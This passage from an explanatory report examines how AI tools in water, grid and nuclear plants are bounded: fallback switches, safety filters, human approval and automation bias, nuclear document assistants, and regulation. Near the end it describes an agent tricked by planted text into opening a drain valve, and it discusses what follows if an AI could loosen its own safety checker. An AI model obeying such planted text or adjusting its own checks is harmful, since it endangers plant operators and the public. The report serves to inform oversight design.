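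The fallback needs as much attention as the checker. In the building trials, the old controller took over every second day, so staff knew it worked. A fallback that has not run for two years may depend on a disconnected sensor or an old setting. The fallback also has to work in conditions the AI has created. For example, if the AI runs a reservoir unusually low to save pumping costs, the fallback may take over with too little water to meet the morning's demand. At the butadiene plant, staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal control. For those two valves, this presumably meant adjusting them by hand again, which works only if trained people are available.

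Several of these failures can have the same cause. For example, a power cut could stop the monitor, the switch and the valve motor together, which would invalidate all the calculations above. A valve that closes by spring when it loses power would help, though it might have to close slowly to avoid a pressure surge in the pipe.

### The cost of caution

A cautious boundary leaves part of the plant's capacity unused. With the switch at 8.25 m, the AI cannot use the top 1.75 m of the tank, which is 35 of its 200 m³. Google's narrower operating range had a similar drawback, and the companies planned to widen it as the technology matured. Early switching can also encourage staff to turn the checker off. During the 35-day trial in Japan, operators instead distrusted the AI. They phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had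 not expected.

Replacing a worst-case figure with a measurement is often the easiest improvement. The 8.25 m boundary assumes that the valve is fully open. If the measured inflow is only 0.2 m³/s, the level will rise by about 0.46 m after the monitor decides to switch, even if the AI keeps opening the valve during the ten-second delay. The monitor could then wait until 9.54 m to switch. However, it would need a reliable flow reading as well as a level reading, which adds another sensor that can be wrong.

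Safety filters sacrifice less performance because they correct a command instead of removing the AI, but they can also stop a system from reaching its target. In simulations for *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many filtered systems avoided every obstacle but came to rest in the wrong place because the filter kept blocking the controller's attempts to reach the target. In a water plant, this might keep a tank safely half empty while customers run short of water. Adjusting the controller and the filter together greatly reduced the problem in these simulations.

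Another approach is to pass some information from the trusted controller to the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that does this to reduce unnecessary switching. For example, the AI could learn to slow the inflow at 8 m and reach the boundary less often. This is safe as long as information flows only from the controller to the AI, because the safety proof does not depend on how well the AI behaves. If the AI could also adjust the checker's boundary, engineers would have to verify the AI too.

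A plain switch is probably the best choice for a slow process with plenty of spare capacity, because it is the easiest to verify. A filter is more worthwhile when the plant must run close to its limits for long periods and engineers have a good model of it. In either case, a new measurement is a better reason to relax the boundary than months without an incident. If tests showed that the tank's valve always closed within 90 seconds, 22.5 m³ would enter the tank during closing instead of 30 m³, and the switch could move from 8.25 m to about 8.6 m without a new assumption about the AI.

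## Does human approval work as a boundary?

Many operators let an AI tool recommend an action but require a person to carry it out. GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to support decisions in a power-grid control room, works this way. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it offers several plans for relieving congested power lines, and the operators keep full control.

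Requiring human approval prevents an AI tool from operating a breaker if the tool has no route to the equipment. It limits the tool's influence much less, because it stops bad advice only as far as people reject it. If every plan the tool proposes overlooks the same weak line, an operator can choose carefully between them and still black out a district.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 70% of the errors stops 14 and lets six through. The review is useful, but it is a weak barrier by the standards of safety equipment. An emergency shut-off must work at least nine times out of ten to meet even the lowest safety integrity level.

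Reviewers also reject good advice. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the 980 correct recommendations, that adds 49 rejections to the 14 useful ones. A manager who sees that most rejections were mistaken may press the reviewer to approve more.

The 70% figure assumes that the reviewer has a way to notice each error. Suppose ten of the 20 wrong recommendations come from a pressure sensor that reads low, and the operator's screen shows the same sensor's reading. The advice and the screen agree, so the operator approves all ten. The operator catches seven of the other ten, so 13 errors get through instead of six. The catch rate falls from 70% to 35%, even though the operator is just as careful. At Taum Sauk, an operator asked to approve a few more minutes of pumping would have seen a water level just below the stopping point while the reservoir was overflowing.

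*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists incorrect input among the ways AI can fail in air traffic control. It also mentions cases where the controller has information that the AI lacks. Review is probably most valuable in those cases, because the reviewer adds evidence instead of rereading what the AI already had.

A more accurate tool may make its reviewers less alert. Suppose an upgrade cuts the number of wrong recommendations from 20 to two, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, catches only 30% of them. On average 1.4 errors get through, far fewer than the six that got through before the upgrade, but the plant now depends mainly on the tool's accuracy and very little on the review.

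### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical review, describes two kinds of error that can result. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the automation did not alert them.

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested the first kind in a simulation where psychology students steered around another ship with advice from an imperfect aid. In one experiment, 72 students got wrong advice on four of the 32 trials that required a turn. They followed it 68% of the time, compared with 72% for correct advice, so they hardly distinguished good advice from bad. In a second experiment, the aid was wrong on eight of 32 trials, and 56 students followed 57% of its wrong advice and 75% of its correct advice.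 At these rates, a reviewer would approve 11 to 14 of the 20 errors in the earlier example and reject at least a quarter of the good advice.

Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes, but perhaps not enough for their approval to work as a boundary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

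Other research suggests that experts may be less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of this bias where experts did realistic tasks. Many of the studies that found it used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. On easy trials, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than the public's, after allowing for differences such as age and trust in AI.

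Trained control-room staff would therefore probably do better than the psychology students. But the radiologists were also experts judging familiar images, and most of them did badly. In the ship and mammogram experiments, the advice was wrong in 12% to 30% of the trials where wrong advice could occur. Reviewers would have much less reason to stay suspicious of a tool that errs once in 50 recommendations.

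### Alarms, effort and time

The most relevant control-room experiment, *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), used a simulated formaldehyde plant. The 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, were split into four equal groups that dealt with the same three faults. The first group had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by priority, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI tool that detected faults early and recommended steps.

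In the two simpler faults, the group with the AI tool reacted and recovered faster than the group with on-screen procedures alone. In the hardest fault, where participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms, the AI tool made no significant difference to the outcome. Sorting the alarms helped, as the second group made fewer errors than the first (*p* = 0.034). One such result among about 30 comparisons between those two groups could easily be chance, but the second group also kept the reactor under control for longer.

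The AI group also opened fewer procedures during the simplest fault. Consulting fewer procedures saves time when the advice is right, but it leaves operators with one less independent source for catching wrong advice. The experiment measured how much a working tool helps, so it cannot show how many bad recommendations participants would have caught.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, describes earlier findings on the effect of time pressure as mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The evidence on effort is clearer. In a randomised experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. An approval screen is therefore badly designed if it accepts advice with one click but requires a written reason for each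 rejection.

Even willing reviewers have limited time. An operator who needs five minutes to check a recommendation properly can check at most 96 in an eight-hour shift, even if they do nothing else. If the tool makes 240 recommendations, the operator has only two minutes for each. A command gateway should therefore require approval only for the few requests where a mistake would matter.

### When the tool misses a problem

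Human approval cannot catch a problem the tool doesn't flag, so someone still has to watch the plant. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 204 students in simulated air traffic control. For half of them, software highlighted pairs of aircraft that might come too close, and the students decided whether to act. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

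Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, about half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.46). At 510 knots, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile minimum separation. However, the two groups resolved similar shares of the missed conflicts, and the highlighting group raised more false alarms. These results are moderate evidence that advisory tools keep people more ready to take over than active tools do.

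Students who felt busy or tired did worse. For each one-point rise in a student's own workload rating, on a ten-point scale, the odds of resolving a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. The factor for fatigue was 1.4. Griffiths and colleagues did not find this pattern in an earlier experiment, so a plant shouldn't yet rely on such ratings to decide when an operator needs help.

### Loss of skill

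The air traffic sessions lasted a few hours, so they measured lapses of attention rather than the loss of manual skill, which happens over months or years. There is little evidence of such skill loss in infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the UK AI Security Institute to develop ways of monitoring such risks. It warns that deskilling may emerge gradually and be hard to detect until after a disruption.

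Skills can also disappear because nobody new learns them. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) gives the example of COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use. When 24 million US workers lost their jobs early in the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. AI could cause a similar shortage before it can do a job reliably, if people stop training for work they expect it to take over.

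In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published on 3 December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) connect this to a wider dependence on AI. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They also point out that AI in turn depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable a tool that grid operators had come to need for restoring power. They urge action now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

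This is a forecast, and the pace is uncertain, but it shows a weakness in human approval as a boundary. A tool may officially be advisory, but if nobody on the shift can work out an alternative, the operator can only accept its advice or do nothing.

### What improves review

Independent instruments should help most, because they can reveal errors that careful reviewers cannot see. If the operator in the earlier example used a second pressure gauge to catch seven of the ten sensor errors, the total getting through would fall from 13 back to six. The closest measurement comes from Xia's grid simulation, where independent meters exposed nearly all the unsafe requests that falsified data had hidden. Software judged the requests in that simulation, so a person with the same meters might do better or worse.

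The evidence for showing operators an aid's confidence is weaker. In the second ship experiment, half the students saw the aid's confidence beside each recommendation. They followed wrong advice 61% of the time, while the other students followed it 51% of the time. The difference could be due to chance. The display may not have helped because the stated confidence ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the advice was wrong 41% of the time on hard problems and never on easy ones. A plant should check that a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right before showing it to operators.

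Explaining in advance what the aid considers may be more useful. In the first ship experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students that the aid took the collision rules into account. These students followed wrong advice 68% of the time, compared with 85% in an earlier study without this feature. However, the aid had also changed, and the figures come from separate studies, so the explanation may account for only part of the improvement.

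Plants can also measure how often their own reviewers catch AI errors. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study of 450 nursing students and 12 nurses who monitored patients with AI help. It argues for testing people and AI together when the AI performs well, moderately and badly. A plant could mix 30 wrong recommendations with correct ones in a simulator. If staff caught 21, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 85%. Some of the wrong recommendations should be based on a false reading that also appears on the operator's screen.

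### Working without the AI

The Mail & Guardian opinion article *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026) distinguishes human override, which means that a person can switch the AI off, from operational fallback, which means that the work can continue afterwards. It recommends occasionally running control rooms with some of the AI unavailable, so that staff learn which decisions become slower and which operations they have to suspend. The article gives no measured effect, but the exercise needs few resources and would reveal missing instruments and skills that are out of practice.

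Such exercises need to happen more often than one may expect. If a control room has five crews and runs one shift a month without the AI, each crew practises only two or three times a year. RAND also proposes a reserve of critical workers who recertify periodically and take part in drills. It accepts that a reserve looks unproductive until there is an emergency, and argues that governments would need to coordinate it because markets tend to cut spare capacity.

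Long outages are a harder problem. Only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). The figure appears in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The Australian target is three months of isolation, about 45 times as long.

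The survey figure suggests that few plants can rely on manual work as a lasting replacement, although some of the other 85% could probably continue at reduced output. The figure is the respondents' own estimate and covers manual operation in general, not just the loss of AI. The learned controller in the building trials chose 3,456 settings a day, which no operator could match by hand. A plant with such a controller needs a simpler automatic fallback for long outages, supervised by people.

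### When automatic limits are safer

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, March 2026) describes four ways to divide work between people and AI. The table summarises them and adds what happens in each case if nobody responds.

| Oversight mode | The person's role | Suggested use | If nobody responds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human out of the loop | No routine role | Balancing a grid within milliseconds | The AI continues within fixed limits |
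| Human on the loop | Supervises and can override | Steady operation and predictive maintenance | The AI continues |
| Human in the loop | Must approve high-impact actions | Restoring service after a failure | The action does not happen |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and rules for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery | The AI continues within the limits already set |

When the operator is busy, requiring approval blocks necessary actions as well as unsafe ones. This is the main argument against requiring human approval in fast processes. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation where people are physically too slow, provided that the system's design and safeguards assure functional safety.

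The argument also applies to processes that look slow. In the water tank with the inlet valve wide open, the level rises by 0.025 m a second. If closing the valve required approval and the operator took four minutes to give it, the water would rise 6 m before the valve began to move and another 1.5 m while it closed. To keep the water below 10 m, the request would have to go out at 2.5 m, which would make most of the tank unusable. An automatic switch that acts at once can wait until 8.5 m.

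Automatic limits are the better choice when engineers know the safe response in advance and there is little time to carry it out. They are less reliable against hazards that nobody anticipated. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are better at interpreting unfamiliar situations, although stress and information overload impair their judgement. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure whether automatic limits or human decisions lead to fewer accidents.

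Plants can combine the modes within a single task. The AI might slow a pump without asking but need approval to speed it up, since a delay in speeding it up is usually less dangerous than a delay in slowing it down. The automatic limit should also apply to commands that people have approved. If it independently stopped 90% of the six wrong recommendations that got past the reviewer, an average of 0.6 in every 1,000 would still reach the equipment.

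## What limits do nuclear plants place on their AI tools?

US nuclear plants use language models mainly to search documents, draft paperwork and sort defect reports. According to an October report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), suppliers have offered AI this year to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors, and most have accepted. The language models covered in the report are overseen by people and "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

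Nuclear plants combine limits on data, software access and placement. They choose which documents a tool can search, let it produce only text, and often run it on their own machines. The tool cannot move a control rod, but it can still give an engineer a wrong answer. This matters because much of the work of keeping a reactor safe is reading and writing documents.

### NIVA, an assistant for the whole fleet

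On 18 August, Atomic Canyon (2026) launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) across the North American fleet after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which plants share lessons from past events; EPRI, a research institute; and the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association. Plants that belong to these groups can use it. One assistant answers questions in plain language and another searches accounts of past events, with citations to the source records.

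According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the assistant's answers draw on documents from the three groups and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US regulator. A family of models called FERMI, which Atomic Canyon trained on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, finds the relevant passages. The company started in 2023 by downloading about that many public pages, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025).

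FERMI turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Suppose a question becomes (0.8, 0.6) and two passages become (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), though real lists are much longer. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives the first passage a score of 0.96 and the second a score of 0, so the software passes the first to the language model. The method can find a report of "excessive shaft vibration" for an engineer who typed "shaking pump", but it may also give almost the same score to a procedure for unit 1 and its counterpart for unit 2.

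The 53 million pages therefore improve the search, while a separate step writes the answer and can still misstate a passage. Citations let the engineer catch that kind of mistake, but they don't help when the search misses a record. If an engineer asks whether a type of valve has ever stuck, the assistant might correctly cite four cases and leave out a fifth that exactly matches the fault the engineer is investigating.

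*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a March presentation by Austin (2026) of EPRI at an NRC symposium, describes the controls on the pilot. Users need an INPO login. The partner organisations keep control of their own data and infrastructure, which should reduce the risk of theft that comes with pooling data. A committee of eight industry groups and utilities oversees the project. Atomic Canyon has no seat on it, but the members sponsor the tool and will probably use it, so the committee does not replace outside review.

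A third assistant, for troubleshooting, is still in development. Austin's schedule put it in the second quarter of 2026, but in August Atomic Canyon was planning a pilot for later in the year. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the assistant is expected to suggest possible points of failure and guide staff step by step. That would bring NIVA much closer to the running of the plant, even without a new network connection, because a technician might carry out a suggested step within minutes.

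### Neutron at Diablo Canyon

NIVA runs on Neutron, Atomic Canyon's platform. Diablo Canyon, California's only working nuclear plant, has its own on-site installation of Neutron. Inside a plant, Neutron can search the plant's licensing documents, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records.

The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* explains that Neutron also converts scanned pages into text. This step can also introduce errors. If the software reads a faded "13.8" as "18.8", the answer will match the extracted text, and users will find the mistake only if they check the scanned page.

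The plant's independent safety committee discussed Neutron in February 2026. Its consultant, Richard McWhorter, had watched the plant's owner, PG&E, demonstrate the tool in December, according to KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon’s future to an independent safety committee*. McWhorter said PG&E keeps people as the decision makers and has them confirm that the tool's information is correct. McWhorter saw no significant safety concerns but advised the committee to review PG&E's plans frequently because the technology could affect safe operation. PG&E said the plant had used Neutron regularly since August 2025.

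The committee's October 2025 agenda had already included a talk on AI safety by Yolanda Gil, according to Mothers for Peace's *The Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee meets locally* (2025). Attention from outside the company is valuable, but a demonstration is weak evidence of accuracy. A committee would learn more if its own experts chose 200 questions and marked the answers.

### Nuclearn and the sorting of defect reports

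Nuclearn (2026) describes its platforms as on-premise and compliant with Part 810, the US rules on sharing nuclear technology with other countries. The company told IEEE Spectrum that more than 65 US partners were using its products. In July it launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor readings with operator logs, work orders, procedures and other records to diagnose faults and help engineers manage alarms. Nuclearn reports significant improvements in response time at several plants but gives no figures.

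AI that monitors equipment works closer to plant operation than AI that searches documents. It can read past measurements from the plant's archive, so it does not need a connection to the controllers. Even without that connection, a fault can go unrepaired if the AI labels a real alarm a nuisance and the engineer agrees.

Nuclearn also sells CAP AI, named after the corrective action programme that plants use to track and fix problems. Workers file a condition report for anything from a cracked pavement to a reactor fault, and a screening committee decides how serious it is and who should deal with it. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, an article by the consultancy ScottMadden, describes how AI can do the first sorting. The tool classifies each report, estimates its significance, recommends where to send it and passes exceptions to people.

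| Tool | What it reads | What it writes | Where it runs | Who checks it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIVA | Documents from the NRC and industry groups | Answers with citations | A portal that requires an INPO login | The user, with an industry committee overseeing the project |
| Neutron | Diablo Canyon's own records | Search results and summaries | On site | The user, with the safety committee following PG&E's plans |
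| Equipment AI | Sensor history, logs, work orders and other records | Diagnoses | On site, according to Nuclearn | The plant's engineers |
| Report-sorting tools | Condition reports | A category, a significance level and a suggested route | On site in Nuclearn's case | The screening committee, for all reports or only for exceptions |

None of these tools needs permission to write to plant equipment. Their text can still enter the plant's records if an engineer pastes a summary into a report, and a later search may return that summary as evidence. Plants should label such text so that an assistant doesn't cite its own earlier mistake.

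### When a document is part of the safety case

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, make the main argument against relying on AI's separation from the plant's controls. They focus on language models that draft licensing documents. In their view, the purpose of licensing is to reason about the plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe. A model can produce the document without anyone doing that reasoning. They warn that even a very small mistake in the process can have catastrophic consequences.

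Suppose the safety analysis requires a valve to close within 12 seconds, but the AI's draft says 21 and nobody notices. Years later, a technician times the worn valve at 18 seconds and passes it. The AI had no network path to the valve, but its error left the plant with a valve that closes too slowly.

Guerra and Khlaaf also object to giving language models sensitive nuclear data, because they fear the data could help others build weapons. Running the tools on site reduces that risk but does not address their concern that the supply chain behind commercial models is vulnerable.

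In a test described in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, a US government team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day. A team would normally need four to six weeks. The Department of Energy says that licensing currently involves repeated manual reviews and minor clerical changes, which can take years. Khlaaf told 404 Media that AI-generated safety analysis, together with the aim of keeping human intervention in normal operation below 5%, amounted to a concerted move away from human involvement.

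### The industry's reply

Scientists who use these tools say an expert remains responsible for the result. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI can get a draft perhaps 70% to 90% of the way, but an expert then has to examine it. Harter also argues that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test safety measures. FedScoop quotes NRC official Nicholas Buggs as saying that subject experts always validate the output.

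The reply is convincing if the experts have the time. At ten minutes a page, one expert would need about 35 hours to review 208 pages, which would still save most of the original four to six weeks. But nothing in a draft that is 90% right marks the 10% that is wrong, and automation bias may make a reviewer less likely to find it. The reviewer also hasn't worked through the argument as its author would have.

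In the government test, the AI converted an existing safety analysis into another document, so Guerra and Khlaaf's criticism is weaker than it would be for a model that wrote the analysis itself. A sensible division of work would let AI reformat text, find references and flag inconsistent numbers, while engineers write the argument for why the plant is safe and check every safety limit against its source.

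A University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory project to model how heat moves through nuclear fuel will give a language model a limited role. The project's leader, Laura de Sousa Oliveira, told Cowboy State Daily that the language model will link existing simulation programs, move data between them and catch common errors, but will not invent physics or methods. Engineers can test the simulation programs separately, so the main remaining risk is that the language model passes them the wrong data.

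### Reports that nobody reviews

ScottMadden raises the possibility that some condition reports need not go to the screening committee. This would remove the reviewer that the industry's reply depends on. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) that AI should help workers do more and never replace them, but software would replace a human check on any report that skipped the committee.

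Suppose a plant receives 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 are serious. The tool flags 95 of the serious ones and wrongly flags 990 (10%) of the other 9,900. The committee then reviews 1,085 reports instead of 10,000, but five serious ones go into the routine queue each year. Overall accuracy is a poor measure because a tool that rated every report as minor would be 99% accurate and still miss all 100 serious ones.

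Spot checks would probably not reveal the problem. If the committee read 500 of the 8,915 unflagged reports and found nothing serious, the rate of missed reports would be below 0.6% by the rule of three, so as many as 53 serious reports could still be in the queue. A better test is to have the tool sort every report for a year while the committee still reads them all. If the tool flagged 95 of the 100 serious reports, the plant could be 95% confident that the tool's detection rate was between about 89% and 98%.

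Such a trial should also measure how many reports the committee misses. At 40 reports each working day, its members will miss some, and a tool that misses five a year might be an improvement. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about licensing applies only partly to these reports, because the consequences of misfiling one vary so much. A misfiled report of cracked pavement matters very little, but a note that a level sensor's pipe has come loose might read like a routine repair, and misfiling it could hide the kind of fault that emptied the reservoir at Taum Sauk.

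Plants can therefore use a fixed rule alongside the AI's rating. For instance, ordinary software could send the committee every report that mentions equipment on a list of safety-related parts, whatever the AI recommends. Workers sometimes leave out the equipment number, so reports without one should go to the committee too. The rule would still miss a pattern across several reports that each look minor, so someone should also check for such patterns regularly.

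### What anyone has measured

Most published figures measure speed or adoption. PG&E's goal for Neutron is to cut searches from hours to seconds, according to *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* in Communications of the ACM. Nuclearn's tools can reduce search times at the reactor developer NuScale by up to 80%, according to the companies' own announcement, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International (2026). Neither figure measures how often the tools' answers are right.

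Atomic Canyon's launch statement for NIVA gives no accuracy figures. Nuclear Engineering International cites no test or error count to support its claim that the work at Diablo Canyon proves the AI can handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors.

ScottMadden has tracked more than 60 AI deployments at over ten US nuclear operators. About 60% were in active use with no quantified operating benefit, although staff reported saving time. ScottMadden sells advice on such projects, so it has an interest in finding room for improvement, but the result is consistent with the shortage of published figures elsewhere.

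The closest thing to an accuracy measurement is for a different tool, an assistant that answers questions about dismantling old plants. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, EPRI, 2026) reports that in early tests it answered 80% of an expert-chosen set of questions correctly or partly correctly. It got the other 20% wrong or failed to answer them, and a partly correct answer can omit the condition that makes a procedure safe.

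A shared test would help buyers compare products. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory set out in September 2025 to build the first comprehensive benchmarks for language models and document search in nuclear work, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). The laboratory's involvement is reassuring, but a supplier should not choose the questions used to score its own product. Outside researchers could also test the search models directly, because Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped train them, describes them as open source. The researchers should count both the wrong answers a search produces and the relevant records it misses.

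### AI closer to the process

The evidence is better for some tools that do more technical work. ScottMadden finds the strongest signs of lasting value in software that optimises the design of reactor cores. One or more operators have used it across their fleets for several operating cycles, with publicly documented fuel savings. EPRI is developing AI for ultrasonic inspections, in which a device on site processes the scans, keeps all the data local and marks the regions that an examiner should review. Engineers can compare both tools' output with something measurable, such as fuel use or a known flaw in a test piece.

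Some operators outside the nuclear industry, such as Drayton Valley's waterworks, let AI act on the process itself. *AI deployment in electricity networks* (Yu, 2025) recommends clear governance for increasing AI autonomy on the British grid. An error by a learned controller is more immediately dangerous than a bad document search, but it is often easier to detect. A wrong dose at a waterworks should show up in the water-quality readings within hours, and an automatic limit can correct it. But if an AI tool sends a report of a serious defect to the wrong queue, no alarm goes off, and the plant may not discover the mistake until the equipment fails.

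## What do regulators and standards require?

Few binding rules specify what an AI tool in a plant may read, command or connect to. Most of the limits described so far come from voluntary guidance or operators' engineers. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, whose duties for critical infrastructure start in December 2027. Older security rules, such as those for the North American grid, already bind operators and cover AI tools along with other software.

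### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) is voluntary, imposes no requirements and overrides no existing legal duty, according to its disclaimer. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, several Australian infrastructure organisations and five technology companies contributed. All five companies sell security products, so they stand to gain from advice to buy monitoring tools, but less from advice to consider established technology before AI.

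The agencies' firmest judgement is that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, where "safety" means functional safety. They reason that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions on its own, and that a language model can invent a plausible but false answer. The judgement clearly covers a model that decides when to close an emergency valve, but not one that summarises the valve's maintenance history. It is less clear whether it covers a model that ranks alarms, because an operator may overlook a real alarm that the model ranks low. The agencies give no failure rate to support the judgement and don't say what evidence would justify an exception.

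They also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of OT. They list three documents on AI security from the European standards body ETSI, but leave operators to judge how well these apply to a plant.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST is planning AI guidance specific to critical infrastructure. Its AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary method for managing AI risks, and a "profile" adapts the framework to one setting. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note by Sheh and Stanley for a critical-infrastructure profile. The profile should help operators turn their needs into requirements for suppliers.

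The note covers two of the three senses of predictability fairly directly. It calls for deterministic behaviour, meaning repeatable output, and gives the example of a plant-monitoring system that is itself monitored for changes outside its "verified regions of validity", which resemble an operating domain. It sets no error rates or limits on output, so an operator cannot yet use it to accept or reject a product.

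NIST does not appear to have published a draft of the profile by early December. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists only the concept note, and NIST says there that it is also revising the framework itself. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites operators to join a group that will comment on the work, so they can still influence the profile.

NIST has made more progress on general OT security. In September it released a draft fourth revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with new material on water systems, freight rail and zero trust. Comments closed on 30 November. None of the main changes NIST announced is specifically about AI.

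### "Super intelligence" in US documents

Newer US government documents may not use the term "AI". The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, tells agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and agencies don't have to revise older regulations or contracts. In a new federal report, "super intelligence" can therefore refer to a simple model that predicts pump failures.

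Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* warns of complications if federal terms differ from those in international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. Operators can reduce the confusion by writing contracts that both name the technology and describe what the tool does, such as "software that recommends or changes pump settings".

The new term appears in the voluntary practices for AI incidents that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents, but operators can use them too. They include giving each agent only the access it needs and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations.

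The practices define an "SI control incident" as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's controls. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, this includes moving physical equipment without authorisation. But if planted text tricks an agent into opening a drain valve, the agencies treat the action as instructed by the attacker, so it is not mainly a control incident. A plant that records only control incidents could therefore miss prompt injections that cause the same physical harm.

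### How voluntary guidance gains force

Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. For example, federal procurement rules require contractors to implement NIST's general catalogue of security controls (Mondaq, *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*). Guidance can also influence lawsuits and inspections. Crowell & Moring (2026) expects that NIST's draft profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. An operator that ignores CISA's voluntary advice may therefore have to explain why after an accident.

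Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies where an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The organisation deploying the system must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or another recognised one. The Act does not prescribe a particular data limit, command gateway or network design, so a utility could comply whether it gave its AI read-only access or let it control pumps.

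### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk in Europe?

The main safety requirements in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of electricity, heating, gas or water.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. An AI system qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimisation or convenience, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

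A dosing controller may be a safety component if its failure could result in a wrong dose that makes customers ill. This applies even if the supplier describes it as an optimisation tool for saving chemicals.

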